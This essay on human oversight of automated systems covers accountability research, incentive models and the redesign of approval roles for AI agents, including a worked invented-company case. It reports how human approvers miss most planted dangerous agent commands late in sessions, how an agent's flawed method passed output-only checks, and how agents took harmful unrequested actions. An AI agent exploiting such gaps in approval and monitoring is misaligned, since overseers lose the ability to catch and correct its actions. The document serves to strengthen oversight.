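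Jurors did seem to pay attention to who could have prevented the harm. Before dividing the fault, participants answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party had caused the harm and had been obliged and able to prevent it. In 84% of the pairs where one party ranked higher than the other on these questions, participants assigned the higher-ranked party at least as much fault. When Nguyen and colleagues shuffled the shares at random, the figure was about 58%. The ranking combines duty with ability, so it doesn't show how much ability mattered by itself. Courts could still try asking jurors, before they assign percentages, whether the overseer had enough time and authority to act. Researchers could test this by giving mock jurors the drone accident, with and without those questions, and comparing how much fault they assign to the supervisor, the company and the pedestrian.

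## What personal accountability does to an overseer's vigilance

People who know they must answer for a mistake may watch more carefully, so a rule that protects the drone supervisor from blame could make her less alert. If it did, pedestrians would be at greater risk.

### Whether accountable people check more

The earliest experiments used simple flight simulations. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka first measured how much vigilance people lose when a computer helps them. Eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events, but it failed to announce six out of 100. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, although they knew their gauges were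 always accurate. Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 compared with 84.

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) used a simulation to test whether accountability reduces two kinds of error: missing a problem that the automation didn't flag, and following the automation's advice when it is wrong. Students who expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Accountability for response speed or for tracking the target did not have this benefit. An employer who holds an overseer to account for how quickly she handles requests should therefore not expect her to check more carefully.

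The result was different for professionals. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that imposing accountability on pilots made no significant difference to their performance in an airline-type cockpit. Pilots who said they felt accountable regardless did perform better, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. Pilots already answer for their flights, so an experimenter can add little accountability. Most overseers also have a job to lose, so they resemble pilots more than students.

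In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) found only one other published experiment on accountability in supervising automation. In that experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017), 52 students did a simulated combat task with a decision aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. According to Wilkins, accountability reduced errors there too.

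Wilkins then had 40 people play a simulation game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups shared different amounts of resources and achieved different scores, but they did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. It is therefore unclear whether expecting an interview made people feel accountable or the other group took the game less seriously.

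Telling people that they are responsible may not make them more vigilant. In *Check the box!* (2023), 93 participants shortlisted job applicants using an AI-based dashboard. Those who read about possible system errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, but those who read that they were responsible for the decision did not. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a survey in which people accepted responsibility for operating a self-driving car, but their sense of agency did not significantly influence whether they intended to take back control in an emergency.

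Real stakes have more effect than reminders. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people questions about obscure visual details in films. The language model they used almost always got these questions wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, much as an overseer can refer a doubtful case to somebody else. In some conditions, they gained money for correct answers and lost it for wrong ones. In one of the five experiments, 843 participants were reminded of the stakes before every question.

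| | Correct answers | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice, no stakes | 28% | 32% |
| AI advice, no stakes | 11% | 2% |
| AI advice, stakes | 16% | 8% |

The stakes also led participants to ask for advice less often, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. But the stakes restored less than a third of the accuracy that people had lost through access to bad advice. In an earlier experiment, which paid or charged participants ten cents an answer, those with AI advice were about as confident with stakes as without them. The threat of dismissal might have a larger effect than such a small sum, but it might also do little for an overseer who is already sure that the system is right.

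The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives the objection some further support. It compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. All four used experts working in their own field, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. The survey suggests that much of the bias comes from a lack of incentive to check. But the experts' greater knowledge could also explain the difference, and the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions about mammograms did so despite being experts.

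### Feeling responsible and deciding well

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) found a case in which the people who felt least responsible made the best decisions. The argument for accountability depends on the opposite assumption, that an overseer who feels less responsible will do worse.

The study's 274 participants supervised an autonomous delivery drone in ten 40-second videos. In each video, a sound signalled a critical situation, such as bad weather. Ten seconds later the video stopped, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of the actions selectable and greyed out the rest as unsafe. In the last video, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would experience at least one.

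Participants with a single option felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six. They also felt they had done less to cause it and understood it less well. Over the first nine videos, they decided faster and more accurately than everyone else. Participants with two, four or six options did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how responsible they felt.

The number of options did not change how responsible participants thought the developer was, so the responsibility that one group no longer felt did not move to the company behind the system. The abstract reports no change for the AI system either, but the detailed results show a significant difference between one option and six. Participants did not rate the deployer, which sets most of the conditions of an oversight role.

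The gain in accuracy is partly a result of the experiment's design. In the first nine videos, the software never greyed out the correct action, so a participant left with one option could go wrong almost only by rejecting it. The experiment shows that people who feel little responsibility can get good results when the software is right, but not that they would notice when it was wrong. Participants rejected all the actions in fewer than 2% of their decisions.

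The last video also shows why felt responsibility is a poor target for designers. No action would have saved the drone, but participants with several options still felt more responsible than those with one. They may have been thinking of earlier crashes they had caused. But if they felt more responsible only because they had a choice, a company could make its overseers feel more responsible by adding useless buttons. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices and say it would be unreasonable to hold a person morally responsible on the basis of them.

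### When a penalty improves safety

A small model shows when the objection is right. Suppose a loan officer reviews an AI system's recommendations, 2% of which are wrong. She decides what share of a full check to carry out, and that share, e, is also her chance of catching an error. Checking costs her effort worth ½e² dollars per application, so each extra bit of care is harder than the last. Her employer fines her L dollars for every error she misses. Her expected cost per application is:

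cost = 0.02 × (1 − e) × L + ½e²

If she has enough time, this is lowest when e = 0.02 × L, so a higher fine makes her check more. But a full check takes four minutes, and at 300 applications a day she has only 96 seconds for each, so she can do at most 40% of a full check.

| Fine per missed error | Applications per day | Check she would choose | Check she has time for | Errors missed per 1,000 applications | Fines per 1,000 applications |
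|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 300 | 20% | 40% | 16 | $160 |
| $20 | 300 | 40% | 40% | 12 | $240 |
| $40 | 300 | 80% | 40% | 12 | $480 |
| $40 | 150 | 80% | 80% | 4 | $160 |

Raising the fine from $10 to $20 prevents four errors, because she has time to spare. Raising it again to $40 prevents none and only doubles what she pays. Halving her workload then prevents another eight. But with a $10 fine, halving her workload would prevent none, because she would still choose to do 20% of a check. Time and accountability are both necessary, so the employer should find out which is missing before adding either. No increase in the penalty would prevent the drone supervisor's bad descents, because four seconds is too short for even the most diligent person.

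Penalties for missed errors also become less effective as AI systems improve. If only 1% of recommendations were wrong, a $20 fine would lead the loan officer to do only 20% of a check, instead of 40%. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes this as the "human-AI contracting paradox", a term from the business professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* summarises an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua that found a similar effect among recruiters. Those with better AI support spent less time and effort on each résumé than those with worse support, and made worse decisions.

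Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove more generally that if pay depends only on whether the final answers are correct, the pay needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit as the system's errors become rarer. When pay rises linearly with accuracy and the worker is indifferent to risk, the required pay grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the system's error rate. More elaborate bonus schemes can slow this growth but can't stop it.

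The proposed solution is to plant errors and reward people for catching them. If the bank planted an error in one of every 50 applications and paid $20 for each one caught, the loan officer would do best to make 40% of a full check (0.02 × 20), however rare real errors became. Planted errors can therefore motivate overseers as well as measure them. The proof assumes that workers are rational, know how often errors are planted and can't tell planted errors from real ones. The officer would also still have only 96 seconds, whatever the bonus.

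### Outcomes that a person only partly controls

The fines in the model depend on results, which depend partly on luck. Management accountants address this with the controllability principle, which holds that an organisation should judge people only on what they can influence. A factory manager is accountable for wasted steel but not for the world price of steel. By the same reasoning, the drone supervisor is accountable for failing batteries but not for bad descents.

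Many outcomes fall in between. In *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), the economist Bengt Holmström proposed what is now called the informativeness principle, a test that covers them. An employer who can't observe effort directly should use any measure that reveals something about effort that the other measures don't, even if the worker only partly controls that measure.

Suppose an attentive supervisor fails to prevent 3% of battery failures and a distracted one fails to prevent 50%. A missed battery failure is then about 17 times as likely if the supervisor was distracted, so it is strong evidence of distraction. Both would miss every bad descent, so missing one is not evidence either way. The overseer from the prevention chain stops 24% of failures when she is attentive. If she stops 10% when distracted, her chance of missing a failure rises from 76% to 90%. A miss is then only about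 1.2 times as likely if she was distracted, which could justify a small consequence at most.

Holmström's principle can also help an overseer. She doesn't control how many alerts were on her screen or how her colleagues coped with the same storm, so a strict reading of the controllability principle might exclude both from her evaluation. Holmström's test includes them because they help to distinguish carelessness from bad luck. If the log already shows where she was looking and when she responded, the outcome may add no information about her effort, and Holmström's principle then gives no reason to penalise her for it.

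Holmström's argument explains how to motivate people cheaply, but doesn't address what they deserve. In his model, the employer sets pay so that the worker will choose to make an effort, and the employer can therefore predict that she did. A penalty after a bad result punishes her for bad luck to keep the incentive credible. Most people would accept losing a bonus this way, but not being dismissed. Employers should therefore base only modest rewards on outcomes the overseer partly controls, and require evidence of what the overseer did before imposing a serious sanction.

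### Answering for the process or for the outcome

Process accountability requires a person to explain how she reached a decision, while outcome accountability requires her to answer for how it turned out. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the psychological research in 1999 and found that accountability makes people think more carefully only if they know about it before they decide, they don't know what their audience wants to hear, and the audience cares about both accuracy and how they reached the decision.

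Real audiences often don't meet these conditions. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note that accountability can make decisions worse when people anticipate a third party's preferences. If a manager wants a reviewer to agree with the algorithm, making the reviewer more accountable to that manager would increase automation bias.

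The closest test of process accountability with a current kind of AI system comes from education. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, gave students eight suggestions from a language model for improving a data analysis proposal. Four were deliberately flawed; one cited invented references, for example, and another recommended irrelevant data. Among the 129 students in the main comparison, those who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 65% of the flawed ones, while those who also had to justify each decision in writing accepted 41%. The second group accepted at least as many of the sound suggestions (86% compared with 81%), so they had not simply become more suspicious.

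The students had to justify acceptances as well as rejections, so agreeing with the AI was no longer the easier option. They still accepted two in five of the flawed suggestions, and Tao and colleagues found many of the justifications superficial. Some students lacked the knowledge to recognise the flaw. Writing a justification also takes time, so the method suits oversight of loan decisions but not of drones.

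Outcome accountability has a better record when people get frequent feedback. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Forecasters who were accountable for their accuracy outperformed those who were accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time, though the second group shared knowledge more effectively. Forecasters regularly find out whether they were right, whereas an overseer of a reliable system may wait months for a real failure. Seeded errors can provide some of the missing feedback, so it is sensible to judge overseers on process in real incidents and on outcomes in seeded ones.

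### What heavy penalties do besides

A heavy penalty for missed errors makes overseers reject more good outputs. If inspectors in Douer and Meyer's task had lost eleven points instead of two for accepting a defective item, the best strategy for an inspector with a sensitivity of 2.3 would have been to catch 96% of defects instead of 87%, but also to reject 29% of good items instead of 13%. This extra caution is reasonable if a missed defect is that harmful. If the penalty exceeds the harm, the overseer protects herself by overturning more correct results, which harms the applicants or patients concerned.

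Doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits report changing how they practise to protect themselves. Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2005) surveyed 824 such doctors in Pennsylvania, and 93% said they practised defensive medicine, such as ordering unnecessary tests. In addition, 42% said they had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by giving up risky procedures. These are self-reports from doctors who had reason to complain about the cost of insurance. Still, an overseer under similar pressure could fill the record with notes that help nobody, or leave the job to someone less experienced.

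Fear also leads people to hide errors. When Amy Edmondson compared hospital nursing units in 1996, the better-led units had more recorded drug errors, and she concluded that their nurses were more willing to report them. The study covered only eight units, but it shows how a low number of reported errors can mislead an employer.

Aviation has long protected the identity of people who report their mistakes. In 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding, but the warning had not reached other airlines. The FAA set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976 and removes details that identify the reporter.

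Pilots who report within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension for an unintentional violation, although the FAA can still record the violation. They get no protection for crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, or if the FAA has found another violation in the previous five years. This protection encourages people to disclose near misses without excusing serious misconduct. Because reports are voluntary, they can't show how often errors happen.

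A drone company could copy this arrangement, but confidentiality would protect the supervisor less than it protects a pilot, because her employer already has the logs. The company would have to promise not to punish an honest mistake that she reported promptly, even if the logs confirm the mistake. An outside body should collect the reports, for the same reason that NASA collects pilots' reports.

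### What an overseer should still answer for

Overseers should still not be excused altogether, since accountability and real stakes made people more careful in some experiments. An overseer should answer for conduct that she controls and that a fair test or record can establish. She should arrive fit for work, keep her attention on the task for as long as the role reasonably demands, and act on a clear alert when she has the time and authority to do so. The Tempe operator would have failed this standard by watching television, regardless of what Uber had done.

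Drifting attention is harder to judge. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) attributes automation bias to organisational and motivational causes that the deployer controls, as well as individual ones. If most supervisors miss the same alert late in a shift, the employer should change the shift, but if only one keeps missing it, she may need training or a different job. Punishment is appropriate if she was deliberately careless, for instance by muting the alert.

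She should also be accountable for her honesty. An overseer who invents a justification, alters a log or hides a near miss deprives the organisation of the information it needs to fix the role. If twelve drones are more than she can manage, she has a duty to say so, provided she can do so without risking her job. If her manager then leaves all twelve drones on her screen, the manager should be the one to explain the next missed alert.

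## Redesigning the role of a person who approves AI agents' actions

An AI agent is a program that takes a goal from a person, plans the steps and carries them out with tools such as a file editor, a database or an e-mail account. A common safeguard is to have an employee approve some of those steps in advance. Like the loan officer, she is short of time, and she also has to judge individual steps of a plan she didn't make and may never have seen.

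### How people approve agents' actions now

The most detailed figures concern Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. In manual mode, it asks the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that anyone was careless.

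To compare people with an automated check, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They knew somebody was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. "Auto mode", the automated check that Anthropic offers instead of prompts, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

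Combining the automated check with the testers' review would have helped very little. The check let 116 dangerous commands through, and testers caught only six of those, so the two together would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects. An employee who would have to repair the damage might read more carefully. Still, the gap is very large, and the decline over a session fits the earlier evidence that people miss more faults when faults are rare.

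People seem to review bigger decisions more carefully. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, though often they may just want something different. Users also remove approval prompts themselves. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off.

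In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business depends on. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer says he usually runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks on them when he needs to, but goes back to reviewing each action when the work affects other teams.

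Some companies run far more agents than that. In September 2026, Anthropic said about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. If each agent needed one approval an hour, and each approval took the loan officer's 96 seconds, the requests would keep 800 people busy. Reviewing finished work is also a strain, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

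### Oversight before, during and after the work

For *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents do ordinary research tasks. They argue that effective oversight has four components: knowledge of what the agent can do and how it fails, observation of what it is doing, control over what it may do, and the ability to intervene in time. In the agents they examined, developers mostly provided intervention and some control, because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

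These four components overlap with Sterz and colleagues' causal power and epistemic access, but none corresponds to self-control. A company could therefore provide all four and still have an approver whose attention fades after fifty prompts.

Passi and Singh also distinguish three practices: auditing the work afterwards, monitoring it live and steering the agent beforehand. One laboratory task shows why an audit has to cover more than the result. The agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly was close to the group's average, so the result fell within the permitted range and anyone who checked only the numbers would have approved it.

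Checking the steps takes much longer. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, an approver would need half an hour to read them all. An approver with 96 seconds could read about 5%.

For live monitoring, Passi and Singh therefore recommend showing the few signs that reveal a failure. The laboratory's lead researcher used a graph of a walking fly's left and right legs. The two lines should alternate, and if they don't, something has already gone wrong. Checking this takes seconds, but only somebody who knows how flies walk would think of it. However, the graph would still look plausible if an error shifted every label by one video frame.

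*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) is a philosophical account of steering. Its example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. The agent has a sensible reason, such as a full diary, for each meeting it declines, but over a week most of the refusals fall on students who need supervision. The leader would object to this pattern, even though she might have approved every refusal. Approving actions one at a time would also defeat the purpose of having the agent, and reviewing the pattern later would be too late to help that week's students.

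Baum and colleagues propose that the person who delegates the work should first write down what they call a normative agenda. It covers the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a decision to a human. She then inspects what the agent has done and revises the agenda, since she can't be expected to foresee everything.

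This arrangement also affects who should answer for a harm. Baum and colleagues argue that a person who delegates to an agent owes others an explanation for what it does, even if she was not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. This reasoning applies to a manager who writes the agenda, but not to an employee who only receives the prompts and never had that opportunity.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives companies more practical advice. IMDA published the first version in January and a revision in May. Compliance is voluntary, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) notes, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents. IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do at scale,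 and recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions.

In January, IMDA advised companies to audit their human oversight regularly but didn't specify what to measure. The May version of its guidance lists two warning signs: approvers who rarely reject or change anything, and approvers who respond very quickly. It also suggests that approvers justify their decisions on high-risk actions in writing.

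### An illustrative case of 300 approvals a day

The following company and its figures are invented. Its agents write code, move customer data and send messages, and one employee has to approve everything they do. She gets as many requests as the loan officer, 300 in an eight-hour day. An hour of breaks and an hour of other duties reduce her time for each request from 96 seconds to 72.

| Action | Requests per day | Minutes for a careful check | Total minutes |
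|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files and searching | 150 | 0.5 | 75 |
| Editing code in a separate copy | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Messaging colleagues | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Messaging customers | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| Moving or deleting customer data | 12 | 10 | 120 |
| Releasing code to customers | 8 | 15 | 120 |
| All requests | 300 | | 805 |

Checking every request carefully would take more than thirteen hours, and she has six. She must therefore approve many of them without really checking, however conscientious she is.

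The company first decides which actions need a person's approval. Anthropic sorts Claude Code's actions by the harm they could do. Reading files needs no approval, and neither do edits inside the project, because people can review and undo them with version control. Tencent, one of IMDA's case studies, also lets its coding agent read files freely, but it asks for approval once per session before the agent edits them. The invented company stops requiring approval for reading, code edits and messages to colleagues, which removes 260 of the 300 requests. Reading can still expose secrets, so the company also blocks the agents' access to payroll files and to any customer records they don't need.

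Next, the company looks for approvals that cannot change the outcome by checking what happened after past refusals. Ten of the twenty daily customer messages are legal notices, which the mailing system sends at six o'clock whether or not she has approved them. These approvals attach her name to the notices without giving her any power over them. Because the text is always the same, the company has a lawyer check the template once and removes the ten approvals, rather than making the system wait for her.

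Thirty requests remain, and the company makes some of those actions reversible. Four of the twelve data requests are deletions. The system now moves the records to recoverable storage for thirty days, and a data manager reviews them every week to catch mistakes while the records can still be restored. The other eight requests send data to outside companies, which can't be undone, so they still need approval. Code releases also need approval, but each one now goes to 1% of customers first, and the system automatically restores the previous version if error reports rise.

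That leaves ten messages, eight data transfers and eight releases, or 26 requests in total. Each release now contains about ten code edits that nobody has approved separately, so checking a release takes 25 minutes instead of 15. Reviewing all 26 requests takes 310 minutes, or 86% of her available time, which is above the 70% ceiling suggested by the studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite.

The company therefore sets its limit at 70%, or 252 minutes, and gives the releases to a software engineer. The engineer is also better able to judge the code, since IMDA warns that people who use agents to write code may lack the expertise to review it. The approver keeps 18 requests, which take 110 minutes. She can spend another 140 minutes auditing 28 of the actions that no longer need approval, at five minutes each. When either person reaches the limit, further requests wait until the next day or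 go to a trained colleague.

The agents must not proceed just because nobody has answered. IMDA recommends denying an action by default when no supervisor is reachable. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a similar default for some unattended runs of Claude Code, which deny actions that need approval unless the user has allowed them in advance. The new arrangement uses more staff time, but only because much of the checking never happened under the old one.

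The company then tests the role by planting faulty requests. Some have an error visible on the approval screen, such as the wrong customer's name. Others resemble the fruit-fly case, with a plausible result and a faulty method that appears only in the record of the agent's steps. If approvers catch the first kind and miss the second, the screen probably omits information they need. The company also uses IMDA's two warning signs, but only to decide where to test, because a quick approval can be correct.

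In this company, either reviewer can also halt any agent without asking a manager. Passi and Singh want organisations to specify who can halt an agent, revoke its access, require it to repeat a task or contest its output before anyone relies on it. A duty engineer, rather than the manager whose project is late, decides when to restart a halted agent. Nobody faces a penalty for a mistaken stop made in good faith. Engineers also have to define safe stopping points, since halting a data transfer halfway could leave the records incomplete in two places.

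Finally, the company names who answers for each failure that could still happen. PwC Singapore, a professional services firm in one of IMDA's case studies, does this for agents that draft internal reports. Its technical team is responsible for the agents' design and for changes to the underlying model, and users are responsible for reviewing drafts. The "use case owner" must ensure appropriate human oversight.

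Baum and colleagues distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, and argue that responsibility lies in a different place for each. The first four rows of this table apply these types to the invented company.

| Failure | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| Nobody told the agents not to promise refunds (specification) | Head of customer service, who wrote the rules |
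| The rule exists, but engineers set it up wrongly (translation) | Engineering manager |
| An agent breaks a rule that engineers set up correctly (compliance) | The agent's developer, and the executive who accepted the remaining risk |
| An audit revealed a problem, but nobody acted (inspection) | Whoever received the audit report |
| An action that no longer needs approval causes harm | The executive who removed the approval |
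| The approver passes a visibly faulty request, within her limit | The approver |
| She passes it while working above her limit | The manager who exceeded the limit |

She remains accountable, under the sixth row, for the part of the job she can do. Under the presumption proposed earlier, the company would need test results before it could rely on that row in court.

### Where the measures conflict

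Every prompt the company removes is one less chance to catch an error. Whether the approver catches more errors overall depends on how much her attention improves. Suppose she catches a share c₁ of dangerous actions when she sees every request and a share c₂ when she sees only a few. If s is the share of dangerous actions that still reach her, removing prompts increases the number she catches when:

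s × c₂ > c₁

Anthropic's testers caught 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% late in one. With those figures, she would catch more than before if s is greater than 0.05/0.17, or about 29%. The company could therefore remove prompts that cover up to 70% of the dangerous actions. This assumes that a short queue keeps her as alert as the testers were at the start, which nobody has tested.

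Even then, she would miss five out of six dangerous actions that reach her, and another safeguard would have to stop the ones that never reach her. The company should therefore run an automated check before requests get to her, and should not count her approval as the main safeguard until tests show that she catches a much larger share of dangerous actions.

Fewer prompts also make testing slower. With 300 requests a day, the company could plant six errors daily and keep them to one request in fifty. With 18 requests, even one planted error a day is a large share. At that rate, it would take nearly six weeks to plant the 29 errors that can support a 90% catch rate. A company with only one approver also can't pool her results with anyone else's.

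Making actions reversible can conflict with other duties. A customer who asks the company to erase her data can reasonably object if a copy survives for thirty days. A staged release is safer for most changes but delays an urgent security fix. The company needs to allow exceptions in such cases and have a person approve each one.

More detailed instructions can reduce the need for prompts, but someone has to write them. Passi and Singh's laboratory debated whether to give agents only the goal and the data or also spell out the intermediate steps. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions, but detailed ones made the run more expensive. Other scientists wouldn't write down every step, so good results with detailed instructions might not carry over to ordinary use. A company has the same problem if it tests its agents with an expert's instructions and then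 gives the agents to untrained staff.

If an executive has to answer for harm after removing an approval, the safest course for her career is to keep all 300. So if she keeps an approval as a safeguard, she should have to sign a statement that tests support it, and she should answer for the harm if they don't.

### The case for abolishing the role

Critics can argue that the company should not repair the role. If people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands and software catches 89%, better screens and shorter queues may only make a weak safeguard more expensive. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The two groups may have involved different work, and an AI model graded the harm, but the comparison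 doesn't support the idea that manual approval is safer.

Technical limits can be better still. For higher-risk actions, IMDA suggests building limits into the system rather than instructing the agent to behave. An agent without access to the payment system can't make a payment, so nobody has to approve one, and the limit works equally well throughout the day. A nominal approver can make things worse, because the company may count her as a safeguard and postpone a better one.

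But a technical limit covers only what somebody could define in advance. No access rule would have flagged that one fruit fly was standing in for a group, or that students were losing their meetings. Automated checks also make mistakes. The testers caught few of the commands that Anthropic's check missed, but they were working through long runs of prompts. We don't know how many a trained approver would catch with 18 requests a day and a screen designed for the purpose.

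Passi and Singh believe that agents will always need human oversight because some failures are inevitable. That is a good reason to have people set the rules, audit the agents' work and stop it when necessary, but it doesn't justify keeping any particular approval prompt. Users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that a person may do more good by reviewing an agent's plan at the start than by approving fifty separate steps.

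A company should remove an approval step if refusing approval changes nothing, or if attentive reviewers catch too few errors even under the best conditions the company is willing to pay for. It should then check whether a technical limit can prevent the harm the action could cause. If none can, and the harm would be serious, the company should not let agents take that action.

Suppose the invented company plants forty faulty data transfers and its approvers catch only twelve, even after it has improved the screen. If its engineers also can't write a rule that separates good transfers from bad ones, the company should have an employee make the transfers instead of the agents. There are only eight a day, and she would know from the start which data she meant to send and to whom. If the agents were making eight thousand a day, the company would have to do without most of the transfers, so it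 would have a strong financial reason to argue that catching twelve out of forty was good enough. An outside examiner should therefore check the test, as with the caps on drones.

Some laws require a human overseer, so the role can't be abolished. In the EU, the duty to assign competent overseers has been postponed, but it will cover AI systems used in hiring. An employer whose recruiters can't oversee such a system effectively will then have to improve the role or stop using the system. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's case studies, leaves shortlisting and final selection to human recruiters.

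A company that removes an approval step should also delete it from the job description and from every document that lists the company's safeguards. Otherwise, after an accident, the approver may be blamed for not making a check that was no longer part of the job.
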